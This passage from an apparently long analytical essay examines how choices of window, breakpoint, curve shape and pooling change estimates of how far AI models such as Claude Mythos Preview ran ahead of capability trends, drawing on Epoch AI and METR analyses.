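Finally, the index doesn't reach very far back. Epoch AI extended its data to December 2021 but warns that estimates from before 2023 are highly uncertain. Many scores on older benchmarks were reported by the developers themselves, and Epoch AI acknowledges that they might have picked the flattering ones. A LessWrong post, *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend*, objects that the oldest record-setting model on the public index is GPT-4, from 2023. That leaves less than four years of reasonably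 reliable history, though this is longer than most single benchmarks last.

An index can also fill in scores that nobody measured. For example, Epoch AI's figures for ARC-AGI imply a score of about 4 percent for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But the estimate of the model's ability behind that figure comes mostly from other tests, so a history made of filled-in scores would not show whether progress on ARC-AGI itself had been unusually slow or fast. Ho and colleagues suggest that extrapolating from a benchmark's own data may be better when the benchmark measures something the index captures poorly.

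### Borrowing a typical rate

A benchmark with two results has an unreliable rate of its own, but there may be twenty similar benchmarks with better-known rates. A hierarchical model combines the two kinds of information. It assumes that each benchmark has its own true rate, and that these rates vary around a group average μ with standard deviation τ. If the benchmark's measured rate is r, with standard error s, then the combined estimate is

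w × r + (1 − w) × μ, where w = τ² / (τ² + s²)

The less certain the measured rate, the larger s is and the closer the estimate moves to the group average. Statisticians call this shrinkage.

Suppose similar benchmarks improve by 10 points a year on average, with a standard deviation of 3, but one benchmark has improved by only 4 points a year. A new system then beats its record by 24 points in one year. At the benchmark's own rate, that gain would have taken six years, so the system is five years early. The table shows how the estimate changes with the number of earlier results, assuming one result a year and a scatter of 3 points around the trend.

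| Earlier results | Standard error of own rate | Weight on own rate | Combined rate (points a year) | Jump (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4.2 | 33% | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 67% | 6.0 | 3.0 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 91% | 4.5 | 4.3 |
| 8 | 0.5 | 98% | 4.1 | 4.8 |

With two earlier results, two-thirds of the estimate comes from other benchmarks, and the jump falls from five years to two. With eight, most of the estimate comes from the benchmark's own history. Borrowing also puts limits on the jump. With two results, the 95 percent range for the benchmark's own rate is about −4 to 12 points a year, which includes zero, so the jump has no limit. The range for the combined rate is about 3 to 13, which puts the jump between 0.9 and 6.5 years if the rate is the only source of uncertainty. However, scatter can't be estimated from two results alone, so even the 3 points of scatter assumed here has to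 come from other benchmarks.

Using a group of other benchmarks to lengthen a short record is justified only if the benchmark resembles the group. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) includes a possible counterexample. Progress on three measures of capability sped up when reasoning models arrived, but an index built from WeirdML V2 showed no sign of acceleration. One possible reason is that WeirdML V2 gives models only five attempts and no external tools, conditions that developers haven't focused on in recent training. There was also only about a year of earlier data, so an acceleration could have gone unnoticed.

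If WeirdML V2 really is different, pulling its estimated rate towards the other three would make the estimate too high and could hide a real jump. In the table, if the benchmark's true rate is 4 points a year, borrowing hides three of the five years. Borrowing can also make ordinary progress look early. If a benchmark with two earlier results improves steadily by 16 points a year, the combined rate would be 12, and the next 16-point gain would look four months early.

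It is hard to tell in advance which benchmarks are similar enough to pool. Epoch AI finds a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category and 0.68 between benchmarks in different ones. But these are rank correlations, which measure only how closely two benchmarks agree on the order of models. Two benchmarks can rank every model identically and still have very different rates of improvement, for example if the record score on one rises from 10 to 20 percent while the record on the other rises from 10 to 90.

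The group average may also be biased toward slow progress. Rates are known best for benchmarks with long histories, and these are likely to be the slow ones, because a benchmark with fast progress soon reaches its ceiling and stops providing data. Their average rate would be too low, so a new result on a typical benchmark would look ahead of trend even if it were on trend.

AI Impacts used data on naval ships to judge the *Great Eastern*. It had a better reason to combine records than there is for combining two AI benchmarks, because one ship series set a lower limit for the other and no such rule connects the benchmarks.

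Epoch AI's index uses a hierarchical model to estimate how sharply each benchmark separates models (a), not how fast its scores rise. If a benchmark has few results, its estimated a is close to the typical value. In the earlier example, this would supply the missing a for the hard test. But C would still be half a year early if the typical value were 1 and three months late if it were 2, and neither answer would come from the hard test's own results.

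An analyst can combine a benchmark's own rate of progress with a rate borrowed from similar benchmarks. A new result far ahead of the combined rate shows faster progress than is normal for similar benchmarks, but it may still be on the benchmark's own trend. The analyst should therefore report the benchmark's own rate next to the combined one, along with the weights given to the own and borrowed rates.

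## How far back should the trend reach, and when does a new one begin?

An analyst also has to decide where the prior trend starts. An early start includes more results, so no single one has much influence on the estimated rate. But if progress sped up partway through, the estimate mixes a slow period with a fast one and is too low for the present, which makes ordinary new results seem ahead of the trend. A late start avoids this problem but leaves fewer results, so one lucky result can change the rate substantially.

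Suppose the record on a test rose by 8 points a year until two years ago and has risen by 16 points a year since then, and that luck typically adds or removes 4 points in any one year. The table shows the average rate, which is the total gain divided by the number of years in the window. If luck is independent from year to year, its effect on the average shrinks with the square root of the window's length. The last column combines the error from luck with the error from including the slower years, by taking the square root of the sum of their squares.

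| Window (years) | Average rate found | Error from mixing periods | Typical error from luck | Combined error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.0 | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 2 | 16.0 | 0 | 2.8 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 13.3 | −2.7 | 2.3 | 3.5 |
| 4 | 12.0 | −4.0 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 10.0 | −6.0 | 1.4 | 6.2 |

In this example, two years is the best window because it starts exactly when the speed changed, and going back a year too far does slightly less harm than stopping a year short. If the speed had never changed, there would be no error from mixing, and the eight-year window would be twice as accurate as the two-year one. The right window therefore depends on whether and when progress changed speed, which is often what the analyst wants to find out.

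### When AI Impacts starts a new trend

AI Impacts reconsiders which past years to use for the trend each time it judges a new result. For example, if a record was flat from 1900 to 1967 and then rose steeply, a researcher judging a 1992 result might use a straight line from 1967 instead of an exponential curve from 1900. Later results can also reverse that choice, because a steep stretch followed by a few slow years may look like noise in a flatter trend.

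The group's rule of thumb is to start a new trend only after two large jumps in a row, and then to judge the next result against the faster rate. Suppose a record was 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years, and then 60, 90 and 120. The score of 60 is two years ahead of the old rate of 10 points a year. Including that score raises the average rate to 16.7, so the score of 90 is 0.8 years early. After these two early results, the researcher starts a new trend at 30 points a year, and 120 is on time. Without the rule, the average would be 20 points a year, and 120 would be half a year early.

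The rule stops a single odd result from changing what researchers expect next. But when progress really has sped up, the second fast result counts as another jump, even though it fits the new, faster trend.

The world land-speed record shows how much the starting date can matter. AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years when it drew one straight line through the whole history, but found jumps of 12, 13, 25 and 13 years when it used several shorter lines.

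A trend line fitted to a shorter period makes the next result look like a larger jump if progress was slow in that period. The land speed record rose from 39 miles per hour in 1898 to 633 in 1983, an average of 7 a year. But it had already reached 601 in 1965, so it rose by only 1.8 a year over the last 18 years. In September 1997 the British jet car Thrust SSC reached 714 miles per hour. That was two and a half years later than expected from the long-run average, but about 30 years earlier than expected from the 1965–1983 rate.

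The recent rate is a better guide to what people in the 1990s should have expected, since nobody had improved the record quickly for three decades. But an analyst who already knows about the 1997 record can easily pick a window that begins just as progress slowed, which makes almost any record set after the slow stretch look early.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the slope ratio

Anthropic faced this choice when it measured Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The model's system card introduced a slope ratio based on the AECI, Anthropic's own capability index. To calculate the ratio, Anthropic picks a date at which the trend may bend (the breakpoint), fits one straight line before it and another after it, and divides the later slope by the earlier one. A ratio of 1 means the index rose at the same rate before and after the breakpoint.

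Anthropic tried a breakpoint at each of the three models before Mythos Preview, and the ratio of the slope after the break to the slope before it ranged from 1.86 to 4.3. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives the slopes for two of these breakpoints. With the break at Claude Opus 4.5, released on 24 November 2025, the slope rose from 15.5 to 28.8 points a year. With the break at Opus 4.6, released on 5 February 2026, it rose from 15.7 to 67.4.

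The two earlier slopes are almost the same, so nearly all of the difference comes from the later ones. Mythos Preview came out on 7 April. If the trend bends at Opus 4.6, the later period is two months long and contains a single large gain. If it bends at Opus 4.5, the later period also includes the ten weeks between the two Opus models, which lower the average rate of gain.

A short formula shows the effect. Let r be the old rate, T the time from the breakpoint to the new result, and J the jump size. If everything before the new result was on the old line, progress since the breakpoint is rT plus the extra rJ. Dividing by T gives the later slope, and dividing that by r gives

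slope ratio = 1 + J/T

The same jump looks like a larger change of speed when the breakpoint is closer to the new result. For a model that is four months early, the ratio is 3 if the breakpoint was two months before the result, 1.9 if it was 4.4 months before, and 1.3 if it was a year before.

The formula can also be used to calculate the jump from the ratio. A ratio of 4.28 over two months implies a jump of about 6.6 months, and a ratio of 1.86 over 4.4 months implies a jump of about 3.8 months. The jumps also differ, but by less than the ratios do. The choice of breakpoint also determines whether the ratio is above 2, the speed-up named in Anthropic's policy. Anthropic relied on other evidence, including interviews with the people behind the gains, to conclude that it hadn't crossed that threshold.

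Slopes over short periods also depend heavily on release dates. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* uses Anthropic's graph to estimate scores of about 153 for Opus 4.6 and about 161 for Mythos Preview. A gain of 8 points in two months is 48 points a year, about three times the old rate. The table shows how that rate would have changed if Anthropic had released Mythos Preview a month earlier or later.

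| Release of Mythos Preview | Months after Opus 4.6 | Later slope (points a year) | Slope ratio | Jump (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month earlier | 1 | 96 | 6.1 | 5.1 |
| Actual date | 2 | 48 | 3.1 | 4.1 |
| One month later | 3 | 32 | 2.0 | 3.1 |

A one-month shift doubles the ratio or cuts it by a third, but it changes the jump size by only a month. The jump size is the more stable measure for a single new model.

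Release dates also depend partly on business decisions. Anthropic gave its staff an early version of Mythos Preview on 24 February, 19 days after releasing Opus 4.6. If that version had already scored 161, using the internal date would have given a slope ratio of nearly 10. A fair comparison would also need internal dates for the older models, and if Anthropic had used each model internally for the same length of time before release, the ratio would be the same as with release dates.

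### How far ahead was it?

*Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* gives two estimates of the gain. At the old rate, 8 points would have taken about six months. But progress at 4.28 times the old rate for two months amounts to 8.6 months of progress, or about 11 points. The estimates may differ because of a misread graph, as the article suggests. They could also differ because a fitted line doesn't have to pass through the score at the breakpoint. If the old line ran below Opus 4.6's score, the new line started lower and had further to climb. Both estimates include the two months that actually passed, and subtracting those leaves jumps of about 4 and 6.6 months.

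A later calculation fitted one line to eight models, with no breakpoint. That line rises 13.6 points a year, and Mythos Preview is 5.8 points above it, or about five months ahead of the trend.

Anthropic was cautious about Mythos Preview mainly because of its skill at cyberattacks, where the jump looks somewhat larger. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cybersecurity benchmarks, which mostly test whether a model can exploit known weaknesses in software. Compared with a straight-line trend since early 2025, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead (90 percent interval: 3 to 13 months). OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released two weeks later, was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

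| Measurement | Prior trend | Months ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Slope ratio with the break at Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 3.8 |
| Scores read from Anthropic's graph | 15.7 points a year | 4.1 |
| One line through eight models | 13.6 points a year | 5.1 |
| Slope ratio with the break at Opus 4.6 | 15.7 points a year | 6.6 |
| Cybersecurity benchmarks only | Line since early 2025 | 7 (3 to 13) |

The general estimates run from about four to six and a half months, so "about five months early" summarizes them reasonably well. They aren't independent, because the first four rows appear to rest on mostly the same scores from Anthropic. The cyber estimate uses different data but has its own problems. Epoch AI explains that some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, which was about as good at cyber tasks as GPT-5.5. That version would have been only about three months ahead. Much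 of the gap also comes from new, difficult benchmarks such as ExploitBench and ExploitGym, which may give the first strong model too much credit.

### A single jump or a faster trend?

Mythos Preview was five months ahead of trend. It may have been an outlier, with later models returning to the old trend. It may have been a permanent step up, with progress continuing at the old rate from a higher level. Or it may have been the start of faster progress.

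One new result can't distinguish these possibilities. A step adds one number to the trend, its height, and a change of speed also adds one, the new slope. An analyst can always choose either number so that the line passes exactly through a single new result. The possibilities make different predictions only for later models. The table uses the scores of 153 and 161 to show what each possibility would imply for November 2026, seven months after Mythos Preview.

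| What happened in April | AECI expected in November |
|---|---|
| Outlier, then back to the old line | 165 |
| Permanent step, then the old rate | 170 |
| New rate of 28.8 points a year | 178 |
| New rate of 48 points a year | 189 |
| New rate of 67.4 points a year | 200 |

The differences between these forecasts are much larger than the disagreement about the jump itself. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* considered what would happen if the speed-up were permanent, with a slope ratio of about 3 and METR's time horizons doubling every month instead of every three months. Starting from an estimated 87 hours for Mythos Preview, seven doublings would give about 11,000 hours by the end of 2026, or more than five years of full-time work. The article called this scenario unlikely, and the time horizon reported in November for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was about one working week.

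Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4.7 nine days after Mythos Preview. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports that Opus 4.7 was back on the earlier trend line and concludes that Mythos Preview was probably an outlier.

But Opus 4.7 was weak evidence about the frontier. Anthropic's staff had had an early version of Mythos Preview for only about seven weeks by then, so it may have come too late to help much with Opus 4.7. The two models may also belong to different product lines, since leaks described Mythos Preview as part of a new tier larger than Opus. And because Opus 4.7 did not set a new Anthropic record, it would not affect the official slope.

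Public data up to the summer show a similar pattern. The Epoch AI data from 1 September 2026 don't include Mythos Preview but do include the other Claude models. Between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Opus 4.5 in November 2025, Anthropic's scores on the public index rose by 13.5 points a year. The table compares later models with that trend.

| Model | Release date (2026) | ECI | Months ahead of the earlier Claude trend |
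|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 5 February | 155.0 | 2.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 16 April | 155.9 | 0.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 28 May | 157.7 | 0.8 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 9 June | 162.5 | 4.6 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 24 July | 161.6 | 2.4 |

Opus 4.7 and 4.8 were less than a month ahead, while Fable 5 was almost five months ahead. The scores are too uncertain to establish that Anthropic had added a stronger kind of model to a product line that was improving at its usual pace, although someone looking at this table in July might reasonably have concluded that. The 90 percent interval for Fable 5 alone runs from 159.3 to 165.8, or about six months of progress.

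Anthropic's newest scores fit faster progress better than a single step. *Seth Lifland's Shortform* (Lifland, 2026) reports from a new Anthropic post that Claude Fable 5.2, released in November, has an AECI of 179.4. That is very close to the 178 expected from a rate of 28.8 points a year, and well above the 170 expected after a single step. It also agrees with METR's finding that the AECI rose about twice as fast in the year to October 2026 as in the year before. If this is right, the breakpoint at Opus 4.5, which gives the smaller ratio of 1.86, was the better guide, and the ratio of 4.3 was mostly due to the short period.

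This comparison assumes that Mythos Preview's score is still near 161 after the index was refitted. A change of several points would alter the conclusion. The public index also shows a smaller rise. In *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, Lee gives Claude Fable 5.1 a score of 164, only a point or two above Fable 5. Even that difference should be treated with some care, because Epoch AI has updated its method (Barry 2026, *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model*). GPT-5.6 Sol, for example, scores 161.1 in the September data and 162 in Lee's analysis.

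The same Anthropic post mentions an unreleased model with an AECI of 186.3. A reply to Lifland calls this score on trend because it roughly continues the pace between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5. But if we date the model to early December, it is about 15 months early relative to the trend before Mythos Preview. Both descriptions are correct for the periods they use. The recent trend is more useful for predicting the next model, and the older trend is more useful for showing how far progress has departed from what people expected in February.

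### The 2024 break in the public index

An analyst with years of later results can look for a breakpoint instead of guessing one. Epoch AI did this with 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, 17 of which had set a new record on Epoch's index. It tried 5,000 possible breakpoints, fitted two joined straight lines for each, and kept the date that gave the smallest squared errors. That date was 8 April 2024, when the rate rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year.

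Two lines will always fit at least as well as one, so Epoch AI also compared the models on AIC and BIC, two standard scores that penalise each extra parameter. The two-line model had the lower, and therefore better, score on both: 43.6 against 48.8 for a single line on AIC, and 47.0 against 50.4 on BIC. When Epoch AI resampled the data 2,000 times, randomly repeating some results and leaving out others, the two-line model scored better in about 90 percent of samples on AIC and 80 percent on BIC.

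The size and date of the change are much less certain than its existence. The 90 percent interval for the slope ratio runs from 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. The analysis also didn't test a smooth curve. If progress had been speeding up gradually throughout, two straight lines would still fit better than one, even though there was no sudden change at the best-fitting breakpoint.

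Epoch AI looked for breaks only in the middle 80 percent of the period, assuming there were none near the ends. This excludes any break supported by only one or two results, which is the kind Anthropic had to assess in April 2026. If the trend broke at Opus 4.6, Mythos Preview was the only later result.

The choice of window affects how we judge any model released after the break. Over the whole four years, scores rose by an average of about 11 points a year. At the new rate, they rise 7.7 points in six months, so a model that is exactly on the new trend would look about two months early against the four-year average. An analyst who ignored the break could keep reporting such models as early for years.

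Epoch AI's later analysis fits separate trends to reasoning and non-reasoning models, at 14 and 6 points a year respectively, instead of estimating when a single trend changed. When the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, their line was already 4.7 points above the non-reasoning line, or about nine months of progress at the old rate. Their arrival therefore brought both a jump and faster progress. The earlier analysis couldn't show a jump because its two lines had to meet, which may be why it put the bend in April, five months before any reasoning model came out.

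The first reasoning models also show how little one result can establish. The first to set a record, OpenAI's o1-mini, scored 136.6. The Epoch AI prediction interval for the next non-reasoning record on that date was about 127 to 138, so o1-mini fit the old trend. Its successor o1 scored 142.7 in December, clearly above that month's upper limit of 139. By AI Impacts' rule, the new trend would have started with the next record, set by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025. That start date seems about right, although it was six months after the change.

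The break may also reflect a change at one company more than across the industry. *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), a running thread, argued in November 2026 that the 2024 speed-up came from OpenAI, whose models set most of the records at the time. It argued that Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their rate also roughly doubled. The September data fit this fairly well, since Anthropic's rate from Opus 4.5 to Fable 5 was 23 points a year, or 1.7 times its earlier rate.

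If nostalgebraist is right, one leading company sped up and another later did the same and caught up, so the industry's record did not accelerate twice. Fable 5 was 4.6 months ahead of Anthropic's earlier trend, but only about half a month ahead of Epoch AI's line for reasoning models from all companies. Lee puts GPT-6 Astra at 166, which is also close to that line's value of 166.4 on 1 October 2026. Anyone claiming that a model is early should therefore state whose trend they are using and when it begins.

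### Time horizons over long and short windows

Growth in METR's time horizons also sped up. They doubled about every seven months over the full history but about every four months over recent windows. Epoch AI applied its breakpoint method to METR's data and found that growth became 40 percent faster in October 2024, which would shorten a seven-month doubling time to five months.

According to Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index*, 5 points on the index corresponded to roughly one doubling of METR's time horizon when the index was launched. At that rate, 8.3 points a year means a doubling every 7.2 months, and 15.5 points a year means one every 3.9 months. These closely match the doubling times from METR's long and short windows.

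Removing about 20 percent of the results at random and fitting the line again can show whether a doubling time depends on a few of them. METR's data, as Epoch AI reproduces them, include nine OpenAI models that set a company record between November 2019 and November 2025. The table shows the doubling time for all nine and for the five most recent, which start with o1-preview in September 2024. It also shows the range of doubling times from every possible removal.

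| Window | Models | Doubling time (months) | Models removed | Range after removal (months) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since November 2019 | 9 | 6.2 | Any 2 | 6.0 to 6.6 |
| Since September 2024 | 5 | 4.8 | Any 1 | 4.0 to 5.4 |

Leaving out one model at a time hardly changes the long-window estimate, but the short-window estimate varies by more than a third. Leaving out GPT-5.1 Codex Max shortens it from 4.8 months to 4.0. Every short-window estimate is still faster than every long-window one, so no single model is responsible for the difference. The test doesn't cover errors that affect several models at once, such as a set of tasks that happens to suit reasoning models.

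The choice of window affects how far ahead of the trend a new model appears. METR estimated Claude Opus 4.5's horizon at 289 minutes in November 2025, five days after GPT-5.1 Codex Max had reached 162 minutes. That increase is 0.84 of a doubling, so Opus 4.5 was 5.7 months early if horizons double every seven months, and 3.2 months early if they double every four. A slope calculated from those two models alone would imply a doubling every six days.

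The measurement is an even larger source of uncertainty here. METR's interval for Opus 4.5 runs from 109 to 1,225 minutes. The model would not have set a record at the lower end, while at the upper end it would have been about a year ahead of even a trend that doubles every four months.

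## How much do the answers move when several choices vary together?

The estimates so far have mostly changed one choice at a time, such as the curve, the starting date or the results to include. But an analyst makes all these choices together, and their effects don't just add up. Social scientists handle this with specification-curve analysis, also called multiverse analysis. The analyst lists the defensible options for each choice, runs every combination (each is called a specification), and reports the spread of results rather than a single preferred one.

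Five curves, three windows and four rules about which results count make 60 specifications. The analyst sorts the 60 estimates from smallest to largest, plots them, and marks under each one which options produced it. Readers can then see, for example, whether nearly all the large estimates come from one window.

The analyst still has to judge which options are defensible. Leaving out a reasonable option makes AlexNet's jump on ImageNet look more certain than it is, and including a poor one makes it look less certain. A trend through the median team is a poor option, because that median fell mainly when weaker teams left.

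### AlexNet under twenty specifications

The table combines the five scales used earlier with two measures of the prior rate, one based on the winners' error rates and the other on the mean of the top three teams. The last two columns repeat the calculation with the 2010 error rates lowered by one point, in case the 2010 test was slightly harder than the next one. Every figure uses AlexNet's actual gain over the previous record, from 25.8 to 16.4 percent error.

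| Scale on which progress is assumed steady | Winners (years) | Top three (years) | Winners, 2010 adjusted (years) | Top three, 2010 adjusted (years) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithm of accuracy | 2.6 | 0.8 | 5.3 | 1.3 |
| Error rate | 2.9 | 1.1 | 5.7 | 1.7 |
| Log-odds of a correct answer | 3.7 | 1.8 | 7.0 | 2.6 |
| Logarithm of error rate | 4.1 | 2.3 | 7.6 | 3.2 |
| Reciprocal of error rate | 5.7 | 4.4 | 10.1 | 5.7 |

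In the two unadjusted columns, the choice of scale matters most. It changes the jump by 3.1 years for the winners and 3.6 for the top three, while switching between winners and the top three changes it by 1.4 to 1.9 years. But this ranking depends on which scales the analyst considers. With only raw error and its logarithm, the choice of scale would change the jump by about 1.2 years, and the choice of teams would matter more.

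The one-point adjustment adds between 2.6 and 4.4 years to the winners' jumps but at most 1.3 years to the others. The winners had improved by only 2.4 points between the first two contests, compared with 4.5 for the top three, so one point is a larger share of the winners' prior rate.

The largest figure in the table appears only when two choices change together. The winners' raw error gives a jump of 2.9 years. Either switching to the reciprocal or making the one-point adjustment raises it to 5.7 years, and doing both raises it to 10.1, just enough for a discontinuity by AI Impacts' definition. That result requires the most extreme scale and an adjustment that nobody has shown to be necessary, so it doesn't make AlexNet a discontinuity. But it does make the claim that AlexNet was less than ten years early a little less secure than it looked when only one choice changed at a time.

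### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

In April 2026, Epoch AI applied a similar approach to a longer history. To test whether AI progress had sped up, it varied how it measured capability, how it prepared the data and what shape of trend it used.

The first of its four metrics was its own capability index, extended back to March 2022 with a score for GPT-3.5. The second was the logarithm of METR's time horizons. The third was a mathematics index built from models' answers to individual questions on several tests, ranging from school competition problems to the very difficult FrontierMath. The fourth was an index built from WeirdML V2, after correcting for random guessing and for questions on which a perfect score was impossible.

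Epoch AI prepared the data for each metric in four ways. One kept only the models that set a record when they came out. Another kept the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not they set a record. The other two gave a value for every day, one by holding the last record until the next and the other by drawing a straight line between records. Drawing a line between records prevents a burst of releases from looking like faster progress just because there are more releases.

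It then fitted eight curves to each version of the data. In the formulas, y is the capability score, t is the number of years since the first result, and the other letters are numbers estimated from the data.

| Curve | Formula | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | Constant rate |
| Reasoning split | Two separate lines | Reasoning models have their own level and rate |
| Piecewise line | One line, or two that meet | At most one change of rate |
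| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t) | Very gradual acceleration |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct² | The rate rises by a constant amount each year |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Acceleration whose strength depends on p |
| Exponential | y = a + b·e^(ct) | The rate rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbola | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | The score becomes infinite at time t₀ |

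Because the time horizons were already on a logarithmic scale, an exponential there means that the doublings themselves come faster and faster.

Extra parameters help a curve fit past data whether or not they improve its forecasts, so Epoch AI judged the curves on results it had not used to fit them. It used expanding-window cross-validation, which meant fitting each curve to the early part of a series, recording how far its forecasts missed the later results, then adding the next result to the early part and repeating. The main measure of error was the root mean square error (the square root of the average squared miss) over the six months after the fitted data.

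This test needs a reasonably long history. Epoch AI chose the first windows so that each curve had at least four or five results to fit, so the tests start in June 2024 for its own index and in January 2025 for WeirdML. The two ImageNet contests before AlexNet would not have been enough for even one training window.

Epoch AI also checked whether the choice of best curve depended on a few results by removing one result at a time, or a tenth of a daily series at a time, and comparing the curves again. Any curve that beat the overall winner in at least 5 percent of these trials joined the set of "best-performing" curves. In a series of 20 or fewer results, a curve has to beat the winner only once to join. Membership therefore shows that a curve is a close competitor, not that it is probably right. Epoch AI describes the method as approximate and not a formal statistical test.

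Three of the four metrics showed strong evidence of acceleration, and this held for all four ways of preparing the data. The reasoning split performed best on those three. It combined a one-time rise in level with progress about two to three times as fast as that of non-reasoning models. On WeirdML, a single straight line performed best.

The size of the acceleration is less certain. On each metric, several other accelerating curves also did well, so Epoch AI could not settle on a precise growth rate. Hindsight also gave the reasoning split some advantage. Epoch AI chose it in 2026, when everyone knew that reasoning models had changed the trend, but someone fitting curves in June 2024 would have had no reason to include it. Although Epoch AI tested the curves on later results, it did not choose which curves to test until after those results came out.

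Three of the four metrics accelerated, but all three concentrate on programming and mathematics, so they are not independent confirmations of a speedup. In these fields, computers can check answers automatically and developers can easily train models by trial and error. Epoch AI warns that progress may not have sped up in areas where answers are harder to check.

Forecasts from curves that fit about equally well can differ even more when another choice also varies. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* forecasts when models will succeed 80 percent of the time on tasks that take a person a month. That success rate can be defined for a task of average difficulty for its length or for a random task of that length. The random-task standard is harder to meet, because unusually difficult tasks lower the success rate more than unusually easy ones raise it.

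| Trend in the logarithm of the horizon | Task of average difficulty | Random task |
|---|---|---|
| Linear | February 2029 | October 2030 |
| Power law | April 2028 | June 2029 |
| Quadratic | February 2028 | January 2029 |

Changing the definition delays the forecast by 20 months on the linear trend and by 11 months on the quadratic. Switching between the two trends moves it by 12 months under one definition and 21 under the other. Together, the two choices produce a range of 32 months from the same data.

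### METR's estimate for Anthropic

METR's assessment of Anthropic, published on 5 November 2026, covers a shorter period and a single company. METR compared how fast scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal capability index, rose before and after October 2025. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The earlier period ran from March 2024 to October 2025, although Cotra describes it as the previous twelve months.

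Other reasonable analysis choices gave ratios between 1.1 and 2.9. A ratio of 1.1 means progress hardly accelerated, while 2.9 means the last year brought almost three years' worth of progress at the earlier rate. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, reports the same range and a drop in the ratio to 1.4 when models from other developers are included.

Bot Mutiny gives two readings of the gap between 1.9 and 1.4. One is that Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, in which case 1.4 is closer to the truth. The error would matter most for models released near the end of the earlier period, because raising their scores makes the earlier slope steeper and the later one flatter. For example, if the index rose by 24 points in the first year and a half and by 30 points in the following year, the rates would be 16 and 30 points a year, a ratio of 1.9. Adding four points to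 the score of the model where the two periods meet would change the rates to 18.7 and 26, and the ratio to 1.4.

Alternatively, Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other developers do. The other developers' scores would then overstate their models' ability relative to Anthropic's. If those inflated scores steepened the industry's trend before October 2025, the earlier rate would look too fast and the acceleration too small. In that case, 1.9 would be the better estimate, at least for Anthropic.

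The two ratios could also differ even if everyone's scores are accurate. If nostalgebraist is right that OpenAI sped up in 2024 and Anthropic only in late 2025, the industry's earlier trend already included OpenAI's acceleration. Anthropic could then have nearly doubled its own pace while the industry's pace rose by much less, and both ratios would be correct, one for Anthropic and the other for the industry. Anthropic's policy refers to the company's own progress, so its own trend seems more relevant, provided that its earlier scores are sound.

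METR's confidence interval includes the policy's threshold of a doubling, so the slope ratio alone can't show whether Anthropic has crossed it. METR also had other evidence, most of which Anthropic redacted. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the company's models of 15 July had plausibly already crossed its early warning threshold.

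### A step, a steeper slope, or both

METR's ratio describes a lasting change of speed. Some of the rise could instead have been a one-time step when Claude Mythos Preview arrived. Suppose a step of height h and a change of speed happen together, and let k be the new rate divided by the old rate r. A model that appears t years later should then be

h + (k − 1)rt

points above the old trend. If the old rate was 15.5 points a year and a model is 14 points above the old trend after a year, the ratio is 1.9 with no step. With a step of four points it is 1.65. With a step of 14 points there was no lasting change of speed at all.

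Models released earlier in the year can help distinguish these explanations. A model released halfway through the year should be 7 points above the old trend if only the speed changed, and 14 points above if there was only a step.

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, writes that the public models' scores alone could be explained by a step at Mythos with no other change in speed. METR's graph also included unreleased models, and Mowshowitz argues that the step alone can't explain their scores. Adding the unreleased models raised the estimated ratio from about 1.7 to about 1.9.

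A step could still account for part of the rise. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's graph with different groups of models and accepted that the graph rules out a step alone. But dprkay found that a step at Mythos followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one matched the data quite well when Anthropic's mid-sized Sonnet models were left out. The new slope was 1.69 times the old one if it started ten weeks after the early version of Mythos Preview.

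The choice of models also affects the newest slope. A line through the models outside the larger Mythos family rises by 34.8 points a year, compared with 27 to 29 for the Mythos models. dprkay points out that the two lines would soon cross if both continued, so at least one probably reflects temporary catching up. dprkay's best guess is that Anthropic progressed at about 1.5 times its old rate for much of 2026 and has reached about twice that rate only recently.

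These fits are useful as extra specifications but are weak tests of what happened. dprkay chose the groups and starting dates after seeing the graph, and acknowledges that the scores are uncertain enough for the pattern to be noise. Still, the fits show that much of the disagreement is about how to divide one rise between a step and a slope.

### A spread is not a confidence interval

METR's 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 estimates how much the answer could vary through chance, assuming one specification is correct. If the assumptions hold, 95 percent of intervals calculated this way should contain the true value. METR's range of 1.1 to 2.9 spans the lowest and highest estimates it obtained by changing the analysis, and has no probability attached to it.

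More data from the same process usually narrows a confidence interval, but it may not make the specifications agree. Adding a specification can only widen the range of estimates or leave it unchanged. Each estimate also has its own margin of error. If the interval around the 1.1 estimate were as wide as the main estimate's, it would easily include a slowdown.

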